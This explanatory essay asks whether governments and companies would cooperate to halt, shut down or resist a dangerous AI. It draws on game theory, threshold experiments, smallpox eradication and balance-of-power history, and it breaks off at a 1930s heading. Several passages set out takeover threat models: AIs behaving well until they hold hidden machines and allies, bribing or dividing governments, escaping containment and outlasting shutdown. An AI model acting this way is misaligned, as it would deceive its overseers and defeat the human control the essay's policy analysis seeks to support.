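# Would humanity act together to stop a dangerous AI?

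## What is collective defensive action against AI?

Collective defensive action against AI means steps requiring sacrifice that many actors take together to prevent or stop harm from an AI system. Examples would include shutting down data centres during an incident, or an agreement among governments and companies to stop building more capable AI for some years. The world has done neither on a large scale, so predictions about whether it could do so are based mostly on argument and on analogy with other dangers. Well-informed people disagree widely in their predictions.

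Some expect people to unite once an AI is plainly dangerous. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) objected to the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise of many stories about AI disaster that society ignores the danger until it is too late. Barnett pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and that year's AI safety summit in Britain, both of which came while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to tighten as systems grew stronger, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Barnett's forecast could still come true. Trump has also expressed confidence that AI systems can be controlled, saying people will "always have something to stop them", according to *The scramble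 to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026).

Others expect delay, denial and rivalry. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) examines possible warning shots, meaning events short of global catastrophe that make a larger future danger plain, and concludes that quite possibly none of them will bring an adequate response. Its writers already want an immediate halt to AI development and are arguing against waiting, so this pessimism suits their case, but they do examine each kind of event in turn. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch, a mechanism prepared in advance for rapidly stopping an AI system. The headline expresses the worry that restraint at home does nothing about systems built in America. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*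 (2026) falls somewhere between the camps, holding that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Barnett was forecasting regulation, and Trump was talking about switching off a robot. Success at either would tell us little about the other, and even less about a fight with an AI that had already gained money and allies.

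### Models, agents and copies

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, with hundreds of billions or even trillions in the largest models. An automated process called training sets these numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them exactly why a model does what it does. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs, use websites or send messages in pursuit of a goal with little supervision.

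Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. These sit in data centres, which are large buildings full of networked computers, with the power and cooling to run them. People in the field call the chips and data centres together "compute". Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Once training ends, the developer has, in effect, a very large file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and each copy will work like the original on any suitable machine. The hardware used for training is then free to run many copies of the model. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the resources used for training could run millions of instances.

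Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated the size of OpenAI's potential AI workforce, measured in human workers. It divided the number of tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's models produced each day, an estimated 19 trillion, by the number equivalent to one person's working day. Assuming that a token of machine output matches a token of human thought gives about 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens the model GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks that people had also done gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and warned that the models could not do everything a human worker does. The estimate is crude and out of date. It assumed that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, but Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*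 put the figure at 1.7 million by the end of 2025.

These machines are not all in one place, and the developer may not own them. As of 2026, OpenAI rents its computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies.

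### A halt, an emergency shutdown and resistance

A halt is a lasting, agreed stop or slowdown in developing more capable AI. This section considers halts that governments agree to before serious harm occurs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a likely cause of extinction. The United States and China would lead, because most frontier development happens there, but every other country would eventually have to join. They estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two powers with no enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

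Governments could not do this alone. Developers would have to give up their largest training runs, chip owners would have to admit inspectors, and some researchers would have to drop their line of work. The public would go without whatever benefits the unbuilt AI would have brought. Scher and colleagues think the scheme would have worked technically if governments had adopted it when the paper was written, since frontier development needs large numbers of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can trace, but they say the political will does not exist. In their view, developers who fear catastrophe face a collective action problem, because all would gain if all stopped but each is tempted to let the others make the sacrifice.

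An emergency shutdown is a narrower action that stops a particular AI system, or the machines and networks it uses, during an incident. Those who must act are mostly in the private sector. Colgan and colleagues describe a sequence of measures that starts with the developer, who monitors the system and can shut down the model, and the cloud company, which can help cut its access to networks. If that fails, the operator of the data centre can close the facility. Next come the companies that carry internet traffic, and last the electricity utility and the grid operator. The government's main role is to compel anyone who refuses to act. The public would have to tolerate the outage, which may shut down hospitals' and banks' software along with the rogue AI (an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it).

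At least one major government, China's, officially lists AI security incidents as emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 includes them alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Their inclusion does not mean that China has a tested procedure for responding to them.

Resistance begins after shutdown has failed, when the AI already has its own money, machines its developer can't reach, human helpers and possibly weapons. Nearly everyone would have a role, including armies, power station engineers and ordinary people whom the AI might pay, deceive or threaten. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides cases of lost control into those where regaining it is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". In the most severe of the "extremely costly"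 cases, people would shut down power and industrial production on a vast scale, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. For the "impossible" cases, he offers no response plan, only preparation beforehand, which could include installing manual switches for energy systems. He thinks enough preparation might make it possible to regain control in some of these cases, though still at great cost.

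*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity has essentially lost once it has a rogue superintelligence as an opponent. If so, resistance can work only against weaker systems.

Across the three tasks, the danger becomes clearer as it becomes harder to stop. A halt is physically the easiest, since no machine is fighting back, but governments would have to give up a lot to prevent a danger that many of them doubt. Once an AI holds real power, they would no longer doubt the danger, but they might be unable to stop it. An emergency shutdown falls between these two, because some visible harm would help persuade people and the switches might still work. People seem most likely to have both the motive and the means for a shutdown, though that depends a good deal on how capable the system is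 when it first causes trouble.

### Five steps that any defence must complete

Whichever task people face, they have to get through the same sequence.

1. Notice the danger. A developer's monitoring must pick up the behaviour, or the public must register that something new has happened. Suddenness helps. When harm grows by small increments, people get used to each one.
2. Identify its cause. This is attribution, and it can fail even after an enormous disaster. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen that someone designed with an AI's help might carry no trace of the AI.
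3. Decide. People with authority must agree that the danger justifies the cost. They may draw the opposite lesson: after an AI-driven cyberattack, a government might well buy more AI for its own defence.
4. Carry out the decision. Somebody has to find the right machines and have the legal power and the physical means to stop them. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities could not at present lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity at the necessary speed.
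5. Keep to it. In an emergency this means holding the system down until the threat has gone. In a halt it means years of compliance while the temptation to cheat grows.

Specialists in incident response use a similar list. Gruetzemacher's covers detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery, and follows standard practice in computer security. He insists on neutralisation because lifting containment too early would bring back the original danger, perhaps with dormant copies of the system on other devices. His list has no separate step for deciding. A single firm with a security chief may not need one, but rival governments and companies do, and much of the disagreement about AI concerns that step. Preparation can shorten it. Chatham House recommends protocols that international institutions could activate in a crisis without waiting for states to reach consensus.

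Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the full sequence would succeed about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This estimate is too low if people can try again after a failure, as they usually can with ordinary accidents. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether people would get a second try with AI.

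### Why warning signs might not be enough

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) makes the best-known argument that AI systems could defeat humanity even if people acted together. Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would turn on people and asked what would happen if they did. His argument does not assume superintelligence. Suppose that training the first model with roughly human abilities takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running it takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the model for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

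The inputs are guesses, and he says he has simplified. But the argument holds even if the inputs are far off, because it depends on a population of skilled agents big enough to rival humanity's, and growth could produce that even from a much smaller start.

Karnofsky agrees that people could drastically reduce the number of hostile AIs by shutting down servers, if the hostility became obvious while most of the AIs ran in a few places. He expects hostile AIs to avoid this by behaving well until they have machines and human allies that are hard to reach. Scattered incidents might happen in the meantime, but he doubts they would make the world give up AI. He compares this to civil wars and revolutions, where signs of trouble appear beforehand but the population goes from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly, once people see that others will join them and that they could win. He also argues that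 a balance of power among many companies and governments, each with its own AI, would protect nobody if the AIs sided with one another.

One reply is that an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so nearly everyone would have reason to resist it. In a civil war, people on each side have something to gain, but here almost all humans would be on the same side. Humans too might go from not fighting to fighting very fast. The AIs also might not stay united. Systems with even slightly different goals could come into conflict, and competition among them might give people more time. Karnofsky tentatively answers that there is no clear reason to expect the AIs to share goals, but that shared goals are reasonably likely if developers build the systems by very similar methods.

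The reply is somewhat stronger if AI is clumsy, because a flawed system may well act too early, fail, and frighten people into preparing for a more capable one. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and *AI models are escaping their cages*, a piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, called the incidents warning shots. The If Anyone Builds It site expresses doubt that such events will prepare people for a truly dangerous system, because the system that causes them will be much weaker, and people may respond to that one instead.

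I would put the weight of the reply on the third of the five steps.

A common threat gives people a strong motive to act, but it does little to help them notice a system that behaves well until it is ready to cause harm, or trace harm to its source. An AI could also counteract the motive. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, observe that throughout history groups have gained by uniting against a common threat, and that the threat has gained by dividing them. An AI that offered one government an edge over its rival, or one company a year of high profits, would give each a private reason to hold back, even though their shared reason to resist would be just as strong.

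## Why do groups fail to act against a threat they share?

People who all want a danger removed may still fail to act because each would rather someone else bear the burden. They may also fail because each is willing to help but afraid of being the only one. The two failures look alike from outside, since nobody acts in either case, but they need different remedies. Economists and political scientists distinguish them using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

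### Enforcement and assurance

Suppose that countries A and B face a common danger, and each can contribute to a joint defence or hold back. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. A prisoner's dilemma has payoffs like these:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A holds back | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B contributes, country A gets 3 points by contributing and 4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 0 by contributing and 1 by holding back. A does better by holding back in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because even if A is certain that B will contribute, A still gets more by holding back. A penalty of 2 points for holding back would make contributing the better choice for each country, whatever the other does.

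A penalty needs someone to impose it. Governments fine their own citizens, but no authority stands above governments. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) called this fatal to the common good when countries play the game only once. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* notes that penalties are also very hard to build into international agreements.

Players who interact repeatedly can cooperate without an enforcer, because each can respond to cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation later. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) writes that this requires patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. Dasdan thinks these conditions fail in the competition among AI developers. If one act of cheating could cause the catastrophe, there might also be no later round in which to punish it.

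The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A holds back | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each country does best to contribute if the other contributes, and to hold back if the other holds back. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Once both are contributing, no penalty is needed to keep them contributing. But each must first be confident enough in the other. If A thinks that B will contribute with probability *p*, contributing is worth 4*p* to A on average and holding back is worth 3, so A contributes only if *p* is above 75%. Two countries that both want the defence will therefore both hold back if each is only 70%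 sure that the other will contribute.

Whether a halt in AI development resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what each government believes. A government that expects to gain from having the only superintelligence is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that expects any superintelligence to destroy everyone, including its builder, is in a stag hunt. Better evidence of danger could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if it convinces both sides. If one side still expects to win the race, assurances from the other will not stop it.

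### Large groups and small ones

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups provide less for themselves than small ones. Suppose a defence is worth 100 to the whole group and costs 10. In a group of five equal members, each receives 20 of the benefit, so any one of them would gain by paying the full cost. In a group of fifty, each receives 2, so nobody would gain by paying alone. The fifty could still succeed if one member were big enough to receive, say, a fifth of the benefit. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Large groups without one need what he called selective incentives, such as benefits that a union gives only to dues-paying members.

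By this reasoning, a halt should be easier to organise than resistance to an escaped AI, because a halt depends mainly on a few companies and countries, while resistance might need thousands of firms and officials.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, collected cases in which groups did govern themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had looked after for generations without handing them to a government or dividing them into private plots. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. An official could fine offenders and keep half the money. The conditions Dasdan draws from her work are small groups, clear boundaries, the means to monitor members, and penalties that start mild and grow.

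So the players in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes enforce cooperation themselves, without an outside ruler. But the villagers of Törbel had centuries to get their rules right, and they would have survived one summer of overgrazing.

### The member who does least

The damage one shirker does depends on how people's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways they can combine, and Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global problems along similar lines.

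- In a total-effort task the result depends on the sum of what everyone does. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example.
- In a best-shot task it depends on the largest single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. A dependable way of detecting a deceptive AI would be similar, since one laboratory could find it and share it.
- In a weakest-link task it depends on the smallest effort. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island whose residents each build the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest have built. Shutting down every copy of an escaped AI is a task of this kind.

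Hirshleifer expected people to shirk least in weakest-link tasks, where the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, and most in best-shot tasks, where one success is enough. For example, an islander who builds a low sea wall floods his own house, and his neighbours can't make up for it. In a best-shot task, everyone can hope that somebody else will succeed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in the laboratory.

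Even people who aren't tempted to leave the work to others may hold back because they fear others will. A weakest-link task can be a stag hunt with many hunters, in which one doubtful member can make everyone else's effort pointless. In laboratory versions with large groups, players often sink to the lowest effort. Experimenters have avoided this by starting with a small group and adding a few people at a time, after showing them how well the group has done. Not knowing how much effort is enough also makes cooperation harder. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* that this uncertainty did more harm in weakest-link tasks than in total-effort ones, because nobody can make up for a low contribution in the former.

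Smallpox eradication is a major real-world success at a weakest-link task. Every country had to be free of the disease at the same time, because any place where it survived could reinfect the others. According to Barrett's *Eradication versus control*, smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing countries in 1967. Barrett put the benefits of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, against roughly $100 million in international funding over about ten years. At a 3% discount rate, a permanent benefit of that size has a present value of $45 billion, or 450 times the international funding.

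Barrett's analysis depends on whether the last country with the disease would want to eliminate it once all the others had. If it would, governments need only assurance that the others will act. If it would not, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the World Health Organization had no power to punish a holdout. Poor countries mostly had enough reason to act. India stood to gain around $150 million a year, about as much as the United States, for a total extra cost of some $17 million. It had already tried and failed for lack of technical and managerial skill, so it needed help more than persuasion. The United States would have gained about 50 times the whole international cost even if it had paid alone, which made the world a privileged group in Olson's sense.

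Yet the campaign to eradicate smallpox "very nearly failed" (Barrett 2007, *The Smallpox Eradication Game*). The resolution behind the renewed effort passed by a very narrow margin (Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). Donors gave $98 million, and the countries that still had smallpox provided $200 million themselves, according to the Center for Global Development. Ethiopia had more urgent uses for its money, because it faced a famine and had only a mild form of the disease (*Towards the endgame and beyond*). *Rethinking malaria* stresses that support from both the United States and the Soviet Union helped the programme. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

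Smallpox suggests that strong countries can make up for a weak one that is willing to act but unable to. They would have a harder time with a government or company that profits from refusing, and an AI able to pay its hosts might create many such holdouts. Barrett also notes that a new disease can be cheaper to eradicate than an established one, because fewer people need vaccination. Similarly, an AI with three copies would presumably be cheaper to remove than one with three million.

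Weakest-link tasks, which fail if any one participant fails, are hard even when every participant is reliable. Suppose a shutdown needs 20 jurisdictions to comply, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, each jurisdiction would have to be about 99.7% likely to comply.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the jurisdictions would be watching the same news and feeling pressure from the same great powers. If they always moved together, the chance that all complied would be 95%. But if nineteen complied, the twentieth could be tempted to defect, because it would be the only place left for anyone willing to pay for machines. In the extreme case, exactly one jurisdiction always defects, and it is equally likely to be any of the twenty. Each jurisdiction then still complies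 95% of the time, but the chance that all comply is zero. The calculation also assumes that a single refusal makes the plan fail. If 18 out of 20 were enough, the chance of success with independence would be about 92%, so a plan that can tolerate two refusals is very valuable.

Doubt can also reinforce itself. Suppose a jurisdiction has the stag hunt payoffs above and needs 19 others to act with it. If each is 95% reliable, the chance that all 19 will act is about 38%. The jurisdiction needs a 75% chance to justify acting, so it holds back. The others can make the same calculation and hold back too, which makes them less than 95% reliable.

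### Paying to avoid a probable loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues tested whether people would pay to prevent a shared loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the experiment, in which each member of a six-person group received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version.

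| Risk of losing everything if the group failed | Average kept per player if nobody paid | Kept per player if everyone paid €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 90%, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails has a one in ten chance of keeping €40, which averages €4. Paying €20 to be sure of keeping the other €20 is clearly better. At a risk of 10%, the same player keeps €36 on average, so paying €20 for safety is worse. Even players who cared only about their group's total winnings would have kept their money. The ten failures at 10% therefore do not show that the players were selfish or foolish.

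At a 90% risk of loss, where five groups failed, contributing made sense for a player only if the others contributed too. If the other five players were going to give €100 in total, a player who gave the last €20 would keep €20 for certain, instead of an average of €4 from giving nothing. If the others were going to give only €60, even the player's maximum of €40 would leave the fund short and be wasted. The game therefore has the two equilibria of a stag hunt, in which either everyone contributes or no one does, but players are also tempted to let more generous ones cover their share.

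The break-even risk was 50% because safety cost half of everybody's money. If failure would cost everything, people who care only about the average outcome should pay whenever the risk exceeds the fraction of their wealth that safety costs. By that rule, a halt that cost 5% of what was at stake would be worth it at a 10% risk. The zero in the bottom row suggests that governments which think the risk is low and the cost of a halt is high will refuse to pay, and not necessarily because they are free riding. It doesn't mean that people would ignore a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe.

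### An uncertain danger line

Milinski's players knew that €120 would prevent the loss, but nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or how much restraint would prevent one. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 500 German students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only the range from which a computer would randomly draw it after they had chosen.

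| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 (one group had a 7% chance) |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden drop between the second row and the third. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. Buying pays only if *R* is below about 15.8. In the 145–155 version, the range is 10 wide and the added safety is worth €1.50, but at 140–160 the range is 20 wide and the added safety is worth €0.75. For the group as a whole, buying made sense even at 100–200, since all ten members share the extra safety. Enough uncertainty about the threshold therefore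 turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, as *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* also explains.

Players were also less likely to keep their promises when they had less incentive to give. They announced beforehand how much they meant to give. When they knew the threshold, 98% gave at least the amount they had announced, but only 18% did when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

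Barrett and Dannenberg report that uncertainty about where a threshold lies undermines cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the loss would be makes no difference. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this research to AI but overstates it, claiming that either kind of uncertainty makes cooperation collapse. If Barrett and Dannenberg are right, it may matter less for governments to agree on whether a rogue AI would kill millions or billions than to agree on which system would be the first to do it.

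Negotiators meet more than once and learn as they go, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 Australian groups play a ten-round game modelled on Milinski's. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had an average 90% chance of escaping the loss, compared with 42% for groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the same wide range but received a surprise warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $108–$132, the average chance was 61%, though with ten groups per version that improvement could be luck. A vaguer warning, of $84–$156, did not improve the chance.

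The losses among the groups behind the 42% figure are poor evidence of free riding. Those groups paid in about $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group as a whole, and they often lost because guaranteed safety would have cost them every dollar they had. The losses among groups that received the precise warning are harder to justify. Paying $22 each instead of $20 would have made them completely safe, but only two groups in ten paid that much.

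Governments facing AI don't even have a range of possible thresholds with known odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that uncertainty did the most harm when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds. Groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. Talking helps in other versions of the game too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that talking kept cooperative players contributing after their group had fallen behind, although it did not change how real free riders behaved.

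### From students to governments

How much of this carries over to states is debatable. The samples are small. Five successes in ten groups, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The players stood to lose the price of a dinner, and most were equals and strangers. They also all took the experimenter's word that the danger was real. Governments disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, so in this respect the games probably overstate how likely states are to cooperate.

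In other ways, they make cooperation look harder than it is. Governments can negotiate for months, pay one another, and threaten to restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the ozone treaty does. A few governments control most of the relevant computing power. Higher stakes might also make people focus on the threat, though acting then tends to require more sacrifice.

A government also has to answer to people at home. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, simulated this a little more closely by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies, which push others into paying more than their share, dominated.

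The campaign to eradicate smallpox is a useful check because it involved real governments. In theory, free riding should not have been a problem, yet the campaign was short of money even though its benefits were 450 times its cost. States can evidently do less than their self-interest would justify. They still eradicated the disease, in the middle of the cold war.

The comparisons within these experiments are more reliable than the percentages. Uncertainty about where the danger line lies hurt cooperation in both single-round and repeated games, in Germany and in Australia. Barrett and Dannenberg's arithmetic would be the same if the players were finance ministers.

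### Knowing that others know

In a stag hunt, the choices of players A and B each depend on what they expect the other to do. Besides seeing the danger, A must know that B sees it, know that B knows that A sees it, and so on without end, and the same goes for B. When all of this holds, the danger is common knowledge. Suppose an AI company privately warns ten governments that one of its systems has escaped. All ten know, but each may suspect that the others haven't heard, or didn't believe it. If the company then repeats the warning to all ten in one room, each learns that the others know, and that can be enough to get them to act, even though they learn nothing new about the AI.

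Small gaps in common knowledge can have large effects. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved this in 1993 for "global games", in which each player sees the situation slightly differently. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used the idea to explain currency crises, where speculators profit from attacking a currency only if enough others do too.

In a version with two governments, each gains *g* if they act together. A government that acts alone gets *g* − 1, because much of its effort is wasted, and one that does nothing gets 0. A government will therefore act even by itself if *g* is above 1, and will never act if *g* is below 0. Between those values, the governments are in a stag hunt. If *g* is 0.4 and this is common knowledge, acting together and doing nothing are both equilibria, and the governments can agree on the better one.

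Now suppose that each has only its own estimate of *g*, accurate to within a small error, and cannot see the other's.

1. A government whose estimate is below 0 does not act.
2. A government whose estimate is a hair above 0 thinks the other's is as likely to be lower as higher. That gives it at best an even chance of company, so acting is worth about 0 − 0.5, and it does not act either.
3. A government with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, and it expects no help from anyone below it. So it holds back too, and the refusals spread upwards.
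4. They stop at 0.5, where an even chance of company is just enough to make acting worthwhile.

A matching argument works downwards from 1, so each government acts if its estimate is above 0.5 and otherwise does not. When *g* is 0.4, neither acts, even though both would gain by acting together. If the errors in their estimates are small, both are sure of that gain.

Larger groups do worse. If 20 governments must all act, one whose estimate is right at the cut-off has only a 1 in 20 chance that every other government's estimate is higher. This raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95, so the governments act together only when the danger is almost great enough for each to act alone.

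The result depends on governments choosing at the same moment and reasoning through a long chain of steps, which real governments may not do. The problem can also disappear if one government goes first. If A acts publicly and can't take it back, B compares *g* with 0 and joins, and A can foresee that. A public event that everyone interprets the same way, such as a visible disaster, makes joint action possible again but doesn't guarantee it, and a reassuring public statement could coordinate everyone on doing nothing.

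Mengesha proposes creating common knowledge in advance. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in given scenarios, what would trigger those actions and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format so that those who must act could compare them. Filers might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act, which would add some enforcement to the assurance. Each filer would still have to judge whether its trigger had been met, and private estimates could differ, as they do over *g*.

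## Do people unite against a stronger outsider?

States have often faced a neighbour strong enough to dominate them all, with no court or police force to make them act together. Balance-of-power theory holds that they usually resist anyway, because they fear for their independence. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it finds allies. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979, thought it held in every era. If he was right, an AI that threatened to dominate the world would lead states to form the coalition needed to stop it.

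### Land powers, sea powers and lost kingdoms

The theory's best evidence comes from Europe, where Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each faced a coalition and lost. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examined five centuries of great-power alliances, starting in 1495. The study measured how concentrated military power was, using armies for continental Europe and navies for the wider world, and checked whether other great powers allied with the leader or against it. On land, they often allied against the leader, but only when it was approaching hegemony, meaning control over the others. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) had already reported this condition.

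Levy and Thompson found the reverse at sea. The more naval power one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, and the leading sea power attracted more allies than opponents. They think this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Victorian Britain could ruin a rival's trade but could not march on Vienna, and many states benefited from dealing with it.

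An AI that sold its services would at first look more like a sea power than like Napoleon. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that Europe's record of uniting against conquerors like him may be a poor guide, at least until the AI starts taking things by force.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, made the more basic objection that scholars had derived the theory from modern Europe and then tested it there. The editors gathered eight studies of older or non-European systems, from the Middle East of 900 BCE to East Asia before 1900. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check the power that might come to dominate the whole system. A state that sided with that power against a local rival was bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side. The book classed a system as hierarchical once one state dominated most of it, even if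 some tribes or kingdoms at the edges stayed free.

By that standard, hegemony was the usual outcome. Outcomes alone would have refuted the theory, so the study also examined whether states had at least tried to balance.

In many cases, some of the groups threatened by a stronger outsider have united against it. In 853 BCE the kings of Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller states fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar, and they held Assyria off for about a decade. Their coalition broke up after a usurper took the throne of Damascus. A century later Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, probably to force it into a new alliance against Assyria, and Judah's king asked Assyria for help. Assyria destroyed Damascus and then Israel, and kept Judah as a vassal.

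Partial coalitions have sometimes been enough to defeat a stronger outsider. Only about thirty of the several hundred Greek city-states joined the league that defeated the Persian invasion of 480–479 BCE, and some of the others fought for Persia.

The warring kingdoms of ancient China checked two rising powers, Wei and Qi, but failed to check a third, Qin. Qi Haixia examines why in *Balancing in Ancient China*. Victoria Hui, in her chapter on China for Kaufman and his co-editors, stresses Qin's administrative reforms and its skill at splitting its opponents, partly by bribing their officials. According to the traditional history, ministers in Qi took Qin's money and kept their kingdom out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five. Qi surrendered last, in 221 BCE.

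Kaufman and colleagues attribute Europe's different outcome partly to outsiders. Whenever one state came close to dominating Europe's core, powers from the edge, above all Russia and later the United States, joined the other side. Kaufman and colleagues also consider how much conquest strengthened the conqueror. Where rulers could quickly turn captured land into taxes and soldiers, each victory made the next one easier. The two projects also measured somewhat different things, since Levy and Thompson studied whether coalitions formed, while Kaufman and colleagues also studied whether coalitions worked. The eight systems include several that historians remember because one state conquered the rest, so hegemony is probably less common overall than it was among them.

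In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the theory and concluded that their combined evidence ruled out its stronger versions, though there was a case for keeping a weak one. Under a weak version, states would tend to balance against stronger powers, but other pressures could outweigh that tendency.

Neither of Europe's advantages seems likely to hold against an AI. There is no large human power outside the system that could join late. An AI might also gain unusually much from conquest, because it could use a captured data centre to run more copies of itself within hours, whereas Qin first had to survey the fields and register the peasants.

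### The 1930s

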